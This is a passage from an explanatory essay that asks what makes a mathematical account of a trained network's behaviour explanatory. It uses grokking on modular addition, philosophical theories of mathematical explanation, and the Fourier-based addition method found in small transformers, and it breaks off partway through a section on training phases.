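# What counts as a mathematical explanation of a trained neural network's behaviour

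## The question and the networks it is asked about

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers start the numbers at random, then run a simple procedure that uses examples to change them until the outputs are correct. Because the engineers do not specify the network's behaviour themselves, they may have little idea how it performs its task, even when it performs very well. Researchers often try to explain the behaviour mathematically, by pointing to a symmetry of the task, a quantity that stays fixed during training, or a theorem about the outputs. Some of these accounts do explain it, but others only restate in mathematical language what people had already observed.

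Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. During training, they gave it the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By the end, it was also right on nearly all the remaining pairs, where guessing would succeed about once in 113 tries. The question is why the network gives correct answers for pairs it never received in training.

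Modular arithmetic is a convenient case because researchers know the true rule, can run every possible input, and can analyse every part of the network. It is also a very small case. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, calls it "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that networks now do.

### Weights, loss and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which together form one long list, θ. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each input number is represented as a row of 113 digits, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0s everywhere else. This format does not show that 60 is next to 61. The network multiplies and adds these rows using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It gives the answer with the highest score.

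The loss measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. For this task most researchers turn the scores into probabilities and average the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,b)} \log P_\theta\big(a+b \bmod p \,\big|\, a,b\big)$$

A network's loss is log 113, about 4.7, when it spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers, and zero when it puts all of it on the right answer.

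Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Gradient flow is the idealisation in which the steps are infinitely small and training runs in continuous time, which lets theorists use differential equations. Weight decay adds a steady pull towards zero, of strength λ:

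$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - \lambda\theta$$

Where the loss is flat, only the second term acts, and every weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). So a network that has fitted its examples and has almost no loss left can keep changing. Most of the runs below use Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, or AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay.

Researchers train a network on one part of the data, the training set, and hold back the rest as a test set (some call it a validation set). One pass through the training set is an epoch. A network generalises if it does well on the test set, which a low training loss does not guarantee. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares two predictors that both have zero loss on three sums modulo 5. One stores the three answers, while the other adds modulo 5 and so also gets 2 + 4 = 1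 right, which was not among its examples.

### Modular addition and its symmetries

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 113, adding 60 and 80 gives 27, because 140 − 113 = 27. Hours on a clock add the same way with p = 12, so two hours after eleven is one o'clock.

The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under this addition, which mathematicians write as Z_p. This means that the sum of any two members is also a member, bracketing a longer sum differently doesn't change the result, adding 0 changes nothing, and every member has a partner, such as 53 for 60 when p = 113, and the two add to 0.

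A symmetry is a change to the inputs, the task or the weights that leaves some stated thing the same. Swapping the two numbers in a sum does not change the answer. Neither does shifting them by adding s to one and subtracting s from the other; for example, 65 + 75 also gives 27. The sum is therefore an invariant of these shifts, a quantity that stays the same under all of them. A shift connects any two pairs that have the same sum, so the 12,769 pairs fall into 113 families of 113 pairs each, and the task is to tell which family a pair belongs to. Weights have symmetries as well. If someone exchanges two neurons in the middle of a network, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function and has the same loss. A claim that a network "has a symmetry" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the change and what stays the same.

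Waves fit this arithmetic well because cos(2πka/p), with k a whole number, returns to its starting value when a passes p − 1 and restarts at 0, just as the clock does. Fourier features are quantities inside a network that are sines and cosines of the input at a few such frequencies k. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found them in the weights of a network with 512 middle neurons trained on addition modulo 23. When they plotted the weights running into a neuron in order of the input number, the points lay almost exactly on a cosine of one frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network also uses such waves, and combines them by trigonometric identities so that addition becomes rotation around a circle.

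### Grokking

Networks on this kind of task often generalise strangely late. Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), after presenting it at a conference workshop in an earlier version of the paper (2021). According to Quanta Magazine, the team discovered it by accident when a member, then at OpenAI, went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network suddenly became accurate on data it had not been trained on.

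The tasks were tables of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stands for some operation on two symbols. The network received part of the table and had to fill in the blanks, which the paper compares to solving a Sudoku. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights outside its input and output tables. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the training set was half the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level, roughly a thousand times as long. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Anyone who followed the usual practice of stopping when that loss starts to rise would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training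 data.

Grokking is generalisation to unseen examples that arrives long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues saw it when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, accuracy on the training examples and on unseen examples rose more or less together. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

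Some networks grok without weight decay, and others do not. Power and colleagues trained the division network using Adam with no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) misstate this in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, where they write that weight decay "proved essential" in the 2022 experiments. On a different task, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data that the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions). Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got grokking from plain gradient descent with no explicit regularisation. Theories of the delay have to account for all three results.

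The definition of grokking varies between papers. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the time to generalise divided by the time to fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. A network that fits at epoch 50 and generalises at epoch 500 has a ratio of 10 but fails the 500-epoch rule. One that fits at epoch 10,000 and generalises at epoch 10,600 passes the rule with a ratio of 1.06.

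### Four questions in one "why"

Good scientific explanations answer why-questions, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it in a discussion of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into working parts. For the network that adds modulo 113 there are at least four such questions, and people often run them together:

- Why does it output 27 when the input is 60 and 80?
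- Why is it right on pairs that were not in its training set?
- Why did training produce this solution and not another?
- Why did training produce it at about epoch 10,000, and not at epoch 2,000 or never?

Biologists have long separated such questions. Nikolaas Tinbergen distinguished the function of an animal's behaviour, its mechanism, its development in the individual and its evolutionary history, and *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed the same scheme for machines. The scheme fits the questions here only loosely. The output of 27 is a matter of mechanism and the two questions about training concern development, but correctness on unseen pairs has no obvious place in it, perhaps because an animal's behaviour is seldom right or wrong in the way that a sum is.

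Anyone with the weights can answer the question about 27 completely by multiplying out the rows for 60 and 80 and following the numbers through each layer to the scores, where 27 comes out highest. This trace includes every cause inside the network. But an equally complete trace exists for a network that has memorised 60 + 80 and fails on 61 + 80, so the trace cannot explain success on unseen pairs. Running all 12,769 pairs and finding every answer correct shows that the network is right but doesn't explain why.

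Gromov wrote down a formula that sets every weight of a small network to a value of a cosine, and showed by algebra that a network with these weights adds modulo p, with errors that shrink as the network gets wider. The algebra explains why such a network is correct on every pair, seen or unseen. Because it doesn't involve training, it can't explain why gradient descent, starting from random weights, ends up close to the same formula, which Gromov reports as an experimental finding. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between the reverse question, which circuit a trained network implements, and the forward question, why training should produce that circuit. They point out that training need not discover Fourier features just because those features can represent modular addition. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT found networks using a second trigonometric method that is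 in theory just as accurate, and many more networks whose method the team could not decipher.

Nanda and colleagues propose that weight decay favours the trigonometric solution over memorisation because it reaches a low loss with smaller weights. This does not explain why a network learns one trigonometric method rather than the other, or when it generalises. They trained five networks with the same weight decay that differed only in their random start. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 and arrived at the same general method, but they generalised at different times. A reason that holds equally for all five runs cannot account for that difference, and Nanda and colleagues say in their conclusion that they cannot predict the moment of the switch in advance. A theory that followed the weights from their random start to the end of training would explain both which solution a network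 learns and when it generalises. He and colleagues aim at something close to this, and they too treat the method, its emergence in training and the timeline of grokking as separate questions.

### Describing and explaining

An account can also fail by answering none of the four. Suppose someone fits an S-shaped curve to the test accuracy of a run that groks,

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t_0/t)^{k}}$$

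where t₀ is the moment at which accuracy passes one half and k sets the steepness of the rise. The fit may be excellent. It squeezes thousands of measurements into two numbers and gives a good estimate of the accuracy at an epoch that nobody logged. But ask why accuracy passed one half at t₀, and the only reply is that this is where the measurements put it. Philosophers call the fact that needs explaining the explanandum, and the facts that someone offers to explain it the explanans. Here the explanans is the explanandum over again in a shorter form. The curve gives no hint of what would have happened with twice the weight decay. The word "grokking" has the same limits: to say that accuracy rose late because the network grokked is to repeat that accuracy rose late.

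Regularities that hold across many runs are harder to classify. On a task about permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. If that means one percentage point of the table, a cut from 30% to 25% should make the wait five to eight times as long. This goes beyond the fitted curve because it relates the time to generalise to the size of the training set, but it does not show why a smaller training set should mean a longer wait.

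The same paper contains an argument for why networks needed about the same share of the table to learn division modulo 97 as to learn subtraction. Every number from 1 to 96 is, modulo 97, a power of one fixed number g. If x is gⁱ and y is gʲ, then x/y is g to the power i − j, so dividing the numbers amounts to subtracting their exponents, modulo 96. Because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, the division table without zero is, for the network, a subtraction table with the symbols renamed, and renaming is a symmetry of the learning problem. The argument needs no details about the optimiser or the weights. It also indicates that the similarity should break down if the inputs are written in decimal digits, because renaming would then change what the network has to work with. However, the argument covers subtraction modulo 96, while the experiment used subtraction modulo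 97, so one has to assume that a table with one more symbol is about as hard to learn.

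## What makes a mathematical explanation explain

The renaming argument mentions no causes. Many philosophers of science in the late twentieth century would not have called it an explanation, because they held that explaining an event means giving information about its causes. Some good explanations work differently, as Lange argues in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013). He calls an explanation distinctively mathematical if it shows that a physical fact had to hold with a necessity stronger than causal necessity. Other philosophers have objected to this idea on several grounds, and their objections are as useful as the idea itself for judging the mathematics of neural networks.

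### Strawberries, bridges and a charged wire

In Lange's simplest example, a mother tries and fails to share 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. No way of sharing them would have worked, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

In 1735, Leonhard Euler considered whether a walk through the town of Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The bridges connected four pieces of land, and nobody had found such a walk. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So only the places where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. The walk was impossible because all four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, with five bridges at one and three at each of the others.

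Causal laws also make outcomes necessary, but in a weaker sense than mathematics does. A dropped strawberry has to fall, but only because gravity works as it does, and gravity could have been different. According to Lange, a distinctively mathematical explanation relies on facts that are more necessary than causal laws, together with facts that the person asking takes for granted. Someone who asks why nobody can cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once in a single walk assumes that the layout of the bridges stays fixed. If a bridge collapses halfway through the walk, the walk is no longer an attempt at the same task.

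Lange accepts that the numbers of strawberries and children are among the causes of a mother's failure to divide 23 strawberries evenly among 3 children, since she would have succeeded with 24. But he thinks these numbers explain her failure because they make success mathematically impossible, not because they are causes. The explanation also works without a proof that 3 does not divide 23, and he doubts that one proof of such a simple fact could explain more than another.

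An explanation can depend on mathematics and still be causal. To find the electric field at a distance r from a long straight wire with charge q per unit length, physicists use Coulomb's law to work out what each short piece of wire contributes, and then add the contributions (here in Gaussian units):

$$E = \frac{q}{r}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\, d\theta = \frac{2q}{r}$$

The derivation depends on the mathematical fact that the integral equals 2. Yet Lange classes it as causal, because it explains the field by describing its causes and how they combine. Much of the mathematics of neural networks explains in the same way. For example, the result that weights shrink as e^(−λt) where the loss is flat comes from adding up what the training rule does at each moment.

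### One fact with two explanations

Some facts have an explanation of each kind. Hang one pendulum from the bob of another and let both swing in the same vertical plane. There are exactly four positions in which the pair stays at rest if nobody disturbs it, because each of the two arms can point straight down or straight up. One explanation starts from the potential energy,

$$U(\alpha,\beta) = -(m+M)\,gL\cos\alpha - MgK\cos\beta$$

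where α and β are the angles of the upper and lower arms from the vertical, L and K are their lengths, m and M are the masses of the upper and lower bobs, and g is the strength of gravity. At an equilibrium both derivatives of the energy are zero:

$$(m+M)\,gL\sin\alpha = 0, \qquad MgK\sin\beta = 0$$

Each angle must therefore be 0 or π, which gives the four positions. This explanation is causal because the formula for U describes the forces on the bobs.

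Lange's other explanation needs no formula for the energy. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible pairs of angles form a closed surface shaped like the skin of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus. If we treat the energy at each point as a height, the surface becomes a landscape with low points, high points and saddles (the passes between hills). On a torus their numbers obey

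$$N_{\text{low}} - N_{\text{saddle}} + N_{\text{high}} = 0$$

The landscape has at least one low point and one high point, so it must have at least two saddles, which makes at least four equilibria. The same argument covers a pendulum with lopsided weights or attached springs, although these change the forces and the positions of the equilibria.

The argument uses one law of physics, namely that a system is in equilibrium where its energy is stationary. Lange points out that this is a special case of Newton's second law, which he regards as more necessary than the laws for particular forces. The second law would still hold, for instance, if gravity fell off with the cube of the distance.

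Suppose someone asks why a simple double pendulum and one with springs both have at least four equilibria. Calculating each pendulum's equilibria separately from the forces would make the agreement look like a coincidence. The torus argument identifies the shared feature that makes them agree. A similar question is why the five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random starts all learned the same general method. Someone could follow every weight through all five runs and still not know why the methods matched.

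### Arguments that run backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account lets in arguments that explain nothing. They write the strawberry explanation as an argument with one empirical premise and one mathematical premise:

- Mary has 23 strawberries.
- 23 is not divisible by 3.
- So Mary cannot divide her strawberries equally among her three children.

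Then they reverse it:

- Mary divided her strawberries equally among her three children.
- 23 is not divisible by 3.
- So Mary does not have 23 strawberries.

The reversed argument uses the same mathematical fact, and its conclusion follows just as strictly. It gives an excellent reason to believe that Mary does not have 23 strawberries, but it doesn't explain why. That depends on how many she picked or bought. Craver and Povich reverse all of Lange's other examples too. If someone completes the walk through Königsberg, it follows that the bridges have some other layout, but the town planners' decisions explain that layout better than the walk does.

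Given the angle of the sun, you can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow. But the height explains the shadow, not the other way around. Wesley Salmon, who did much to establish the causal view of explanation, used this example to argue that explanations have to follow causes. Craver and Povich conclude more broadly that mathematical relations have no direction of their own, so the direction of an explanation has to come from facts about the natural world, which need not be causal. For example, the masses of the grains explain the mass of a heap of sand because the grains are its parts.

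Lange could defend his account with his rule that a fact may explain only if it is more necessary than an ordinary causal law or is taken for granted in the question. He uses the rule to reject the explanation that planets move in ellipses because the distances from any point on the orbit to two fixed points add up to a constant, and a curve with that property is an ellipse. The property meets neither condition, and Lange could say the same of Mary's equal division. Craver and Povich anticipate this defence. They reply that anyone can ask why Mary does not have 23 strawberries in the pile *that she divided equally*, which makes the division part of the question. They do not see how Lange can forbid this when he lets the original question include the 23 strawberries.

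In a 2018 reply, quoted in part in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?* by Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), Lange roughly agrees that even the flagpole's shadow has a distinctively mathematical explanation if the question includes enough facts. But he adds that the explanandum has then changed to a conditional fact, that the shadow has this length *if* the pole, the sun and the ground are arranged in a certain way. This seems right about the flagpole, but it does not settle which facts a question may include. Povich (2023), in *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation*, still complains that Lange has never clearly explained the condition.

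Reversals are easy to construct for networks. Gromov's algebra shows that a wide enough network adds correctly if its weights follow his cosine formula. So if a wide enough network gets its sums wrong, it does not have those weights. But its mistakes don't explain why its weights are different; the explanation lies in how it was built or trained. Researchers often infer what must be inside a network from what it does, and such an inference can be sound without explaining anything.

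### Causal explanations in disguise

Jha and colleagues go further and deny that there are any distinctively mathematical explanations. They argue, among other things, that the necessity in Lange's examples often comes from causal facts hidden in the assumptions. They object, for instance, that not every double pendulum has four equilibria. The equation for the torus, as Lange uses it, assumes that every saddle is of the ordinary kind, with two ways up and two ways down. A saddle with three ways up and three ways down counts as two ordinary saddles, so a landscape on a torus can have only three equilibria, with one low point, one high point and one such saddle. Ruling this out requires knowing something about the forces on the pendulum, so the explanation depends on causal knowledge.

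They make the same objection to a theorem about the weather. At any moment, two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature, provided temperature varies continuously around the equator. Whether temperature varies continuously is a question of physics, and experiments have found abrupt jumps at the boundaries between materials.

Their other argument is about how Lange narrows his questions. Lange accepts that the usual explanation of why bees build hexagonal cells, that natural selection favoured bees that used less wax, is causal. But he gives a mathematical explanation of a narrower fact, that bees who divide a comb into equal areas must use at least as much wax as hexagons would take. Jha and colleagues reply that this narrower fact is just a theorem about hexagons applied to bees. They make the same point with a series of five questions that begins with why 23 divided by 3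 is 7.66… and ends with why three children cannot share 23 strawberries evenly. The later questions only add physical detail to the same arithmetic. If adding such detail is enough for a distinctively mathematical explanation, then every application of mathematics can become one, including the calculation for the charged wire, and if it is not enough, there are no distinctively mathematical explanations.

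Lange (2025) rejects these objections in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*. He argues that his account does not turn every causal explanation that involves mathematics into a mathematical one, that the explanations it covers are neither too common nor too insubstantial for philosophers to learn anything from them, and that he has not manipulated the questions.

The objections are useful even if Lange is right. The pendulum example shows that a theorem makes a fact unavoidable only for systems that meet its assumptions. A theorem about gradient flow, for example, does not automatically apply to a network trained in finite steps with AdamW. The bee example shows why it matters which question an explanation answers. Gromov's algebra, for instance, does not explain how training arrives at his weights.

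### Had the mathematics been different

Many philosophers now follow James Woodward, who thinks that an explanation has to show how the thing being explained would have changed if the facts that explain it had been different. This standard applies equally well to causal and mathematical explanations. If Königsberg had had an eighth bridge, between any two pieces of land, only two pieces of land would have had an odd number of bridges, and it would have been possible to walk across every bridge exactly once. Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi, and separately Alexander Reutlinger, defend counterfactual accounts in which the explanation depends on what would happen if the bridges were different, rather than if the mathematics were.

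Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley also want to change the mathematics. They use structural equations, a tool developed for tracing the effects of causes, to work out what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. This makes little sense on David Lewis's standard theory, under which we judge "if A had been true, C would have been true" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. There is no possible world in which 3 divides 23, so every claim that begins "if 3 had divided 23" comes out true, including the claim that Mary would have failed anyway.

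Even if claims about what would happen if mathematical facts were different make sense, they don't distinguish mathematical explanations from ordinary causal ones, which support them too. Povich (2021), in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, discusses a train that leaves at 2:00, travels ten kilometres at ten kilometres an hour, and arrives at 3:00. If 10 divided by 10 had been 2, it would have arrived at 4:00. Povich therefore requires the fact being explained to depend *only* on a mathematical fact. The train's arrival time doesn't meet this requirement because it also depends on the train's speed. But when the question already specifies that someone tried to share 23 strawberries equally among three children, the failure depends only on arithmetic.

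Povich thinks this also gives explanations the right direction. If 23 had been divisible by 3, Mary would not have failed to divide her 23 strawberries equally. Now suppose Mary did divide her strawberries equally. It is much less plausible that she would have had 23 of them if 23 had been divisible by 3, because she might still have had 24. Povich has to refine the account, since an accident could have stopped Mary from sharing out any strawberries at all. He therefore starts from a standing fact that guarantees her failure, such as that this pile can't be divided into three equal parts.

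Povich (2023) takes another difficulty from Jaakko Kuorikoski. When we imagine 23 being divisible by 3, we may just be thinking about some other number, whose properties don't explain anything about Mary's. Povich answers that a statement such as "3 is prime" expresses a rule for using the words "3" and "prime". It doesn't describe an object, so there is no object whose identity we have to preserve. This answer depends on a controversial philosophy of mathematics.

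People who study networks can usually avoid this problem. They cannot make 113 divisible by 2, but they can train a network to add modulo 112. They can also reduce the training data or remove weight decay, then compare the result with what the explanation led them to expect. However, being right about what would happen if something were different doesn't guarantee that the explanation runs in the right direction. Craver and Povich point out that in some contexts it is true that if a flagpole's shadow had been longer, the flagpole would have been taller, even though the shadow's length doesn't explain the flagpole's height.

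### Laws that only describe

A formula can also give correct predictions without describing how the system works. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) sort such formulas by what they can explain. Some are mere correlations. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, but smashing every barometer wouldn't prevent the storm. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, is different because the temperature of a gas does affect its pressure and volume. The law therefore helps explain why a balloon pops when heated with a hair dryer.

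But the gas law can't explain why gases obey it. That explanation has to come from the molecules. Siegel and Craver compare bad answers to such questions with the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

The link Power and colleagues found between training set size and the time to generalise resembles the gas law. If the link holds beyond their runs, it helps to explain why one network took longer to generalise than another, but not why the link exists.

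Siegel and Craver defend a requirement that David Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011. If a model is to explain how a system works, its variables must map, at least in part, onto components of the mechanism. The model does not need every detail, and more detail does not automatically make it better. But a model that gives only the inputs and outputs describes the behaviour but not the mechanism. Addition modulo 113 is such a model. It predicts nearly every answer of Nanda and colleagues' network, but it would do just as well for a network that had memorised the whole table.

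Siegel and Craver apply the requirement only to explanations of how something works. An explanation of how it came to exist has to give earlier causes. For example, the activities of a kidney's parts explain how it regulates the concentration of the blood, but explaining how it came to have those parts requires describing its development and evolution. It therefore seems reasonable to adapt the requirement for questions about training and ask for quantities that have a role in the training process, such as the gradient or the strength of weight decay.

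### What kind of thing is a network?

Talk of causes and mechanisms assumes that a network can have them. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher who works on explanation in AI, holds that a network is an abstract mathematical object, which has no causes in the strict sense. The output for 60 and 80 then follows from the weights and the inputs in the way that 140 follows from adding the two numbers. Buijsman uses the order of execution to rule out explanations that run backwards. The computer works out the middle layers before the scores, so the middle layers explain the scores. He admits that this doesn't work for explanations by constraint. A theorem about every network with a certain symmetry, for example, has no earlier and later steps to give it a direction.

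Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) start from the opposite assumption. They require a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability to meet four conditions:

- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the steps that lead from cause to effect.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that are really there in the network.
- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not some larger system that contains it.
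- It is falsifiable, which means that a test could show it to be wrong.

If Buijsman is right about what a network is, strictly speaking nothing meets the first of these conditions. But the two views differ less in practice than in theory. A network running on a chip is a physical process in which earlier electrical states cause later ones. Researchers can also overwrite a number in a middle layer during a run, let the computation continue, and record how the scores change. That number is a cause of the scores in Woodward's sense. Someone who calls the network an abstract function can describe the same experiment as putting a different value into part of the function, and will get the same result.

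The main disagreement is over arguments such as the one from renaming. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions exclude that argument because it does not trace steps from cause to effect or refer to any part of a network. Their conditions are reasonable as a definition of one research field but would be too strict for explanations of networks in general, because the argument does give a reason why two tasks should be about equally hard. Buijsman's view allows such arguments, but we cannot use the order of execution to identify which of them run backwards. Questions about training at least involve an order in time, since the weights at one step determine the gradient that produces the weights at the next.

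### Five tests

These disputes suggest five tests for a mathematical account of what a network does.

- **Constraint test** (from Lange): does the mathematics make the fact unavoidable for every system of the stated kind, whatever its causal details? The renaming argument passes, because giving the symbols new names makes no difference to any learner that starts out treating all symbols alike.
- **What-if test** (from Woodward and the counterfactual accounts, including Povich's): does the account say correctly how the behaviour would change if the explaining facts were different? Nanda and colleagues' appeal to weight decay passes for their own networks, which did not grok without regularisation, but it fails for Gromov's, which did.
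- **Direction test** (from Craver and Povich): does the account fail as an explanation, as it should, when explanans and explanandum are swapped? Gromov's weights explain why a network adds correctly, and the correct answers do not explain the weights, so his account passes.
- **Component test** (from Kaplan and Craver's requirement, which Siegel and Craver defend): do the terms of the mathematical model correspond to parts, operations or quantities in the network or its training? The cosines that He and colleagues describe pass, because they appear when one plots the weights.
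- **Restatement test** (from Siegel and Craver): does the explanans say something that the explanandum does not already contain? The S-shaped curve fails, because it only summarises the accuracies that need explaining.

An account can pass one test and fail another. The renaming argument passes the constraint test, but none of its terms corresponds to a part of the network, so it fails the component test. A complete trace of how one network gets from 60 and 80 to 27 passes the component test, but it fails the constraint test, because another network with different weights could give a different answer. How much a failure matters depends on the question. The renaming argument needs no components to explain why two tables are about equally hard to learn, but without them it cannot explain how a network arrives at 27.

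## The trigonometric method inside modular-addition networks

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer they had trained to add modulo 113, and recovered a method that a person could follow with a table of sines and cosines. The method covers every sum, whereas a trace of the network's computation on one sum covers only that sum.

### Adding by rotation

Imagine the numbers 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The network represents a number a by the two coordinates of its point, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/p and the frequency k is a whole number. With k = 1, adding 1 moves a point one place round the circle. With k = 2 it moves the point two places, and so on. To add b, the network turns a's point through b's angle. If θ is the angle w_k a and φ is the angle w_k b, two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the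 new point:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The network never has to work out a remainder, because a point that goes past a full turn lands where the remainder already sits. It then compares the rotated point with the point for each possible answer c. A third identity turns this comparison into cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is the right answer. The final score adds up several frequencies, each with some positive strength α_k:

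$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. With k = 1, the point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1, and 8 does leave remainder 1 after division by 7. The scores for all seven answers, with each strength set to 1, are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
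|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a margin of 0.38. Doubling the strength of that frequency would raise the margin to 0.75. Adding k = 2 instead raises it to 1.60, because 0 and 2, which are next to 1 on the first circle, are further from it on the second.

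Using several frequencies matters more when p = 113, because any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. For k = 14, these are the answers 8 above and 8 below the correct one. Nanda and colleagues point out that k = 35 gives those answers a score of −0.99. Answers off by 16 score well on both frequencies, but k = 52 gives them a negative score. A clear gap between the correct answer's score and the others lowers the loss, and weight decay penalizes getting that gap from larger weights alone.

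### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues' network has four main stages. An embedding table turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which copy information between positions in the input, combine the two lists. Then 512 neurons each take a weighted sum of the result and replace it with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). A final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into the 113 scores.

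Nanda and colleagues looked for waves using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. Only six had any noticeable strength in the embedding table, and the later stages made real use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The last matrix used almost entirely ten combinations of the neurons' outputs, two for each of these five frequencies. Each pair closely matched cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), which explained between 93% and 98% of the combinations' variance (100% would be a perfect match). Five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores.

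A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because waves can describe any behaviour on this task. Suppose a network had memorised all 12,769 sums, and gave the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. Its scores would be exactly

$$\frac{1}{113}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{56}\cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The cosine formula would perfectly fit a network that had memorised the addition table, even though that network did no trigonometry. As an explanation it would fail the restatement test, because it would only restate the table as a sum of waves. But a memorised table needs all 56 frequencies in equal strength, so any five would explain only about 9% of the variance, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network needs surprisingly few frequencies.

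Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the network's computation and measured how the loss changed. When they removed every frequency except the five from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. This alone does not rule out memorisation. A memorised table filtered down to five frequencies would still give the right answers, because what remained would be the trigonometric formula. The opposite ablation gives stronger evidence against memorisation, because a memorised table that lost five frequencies would have 51 left and would still get every sum right. When they removed the ten cosine and sine combinations from the neurons' outputs, the network's loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 it would get by guessing uniformly. In four more networks, trained from other random starts, removing the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss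 to between 6.5 and 11.

A network could store the values of the five-wave formula in a table, and editing its scores would give the same results, so ruling this out requires looking at how the network builds the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula made from sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of them. Nanda and colleagues replaced the output of each of these neurons with the value of its formula, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

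They also found that some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. The share of attention that a head gives to a rather than b is close to a wave in the two inputs. The head multiplies this share by the information it copies, which also consists of waves, and this gives products such as cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b). Two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two mainly make the waves stronger. The account therefore passes the component test in some detail.

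The trigonometric method does not fit every network equally well. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network they trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of it. But in one network, trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. They explained 71% to 74% in three networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The embedding tables of the dropout networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

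### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They used two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the scores, so it is low if the trigonometric method already works. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else, so it is low if the network can manage those examples by memory. The two measures divide the main training run into three phases:

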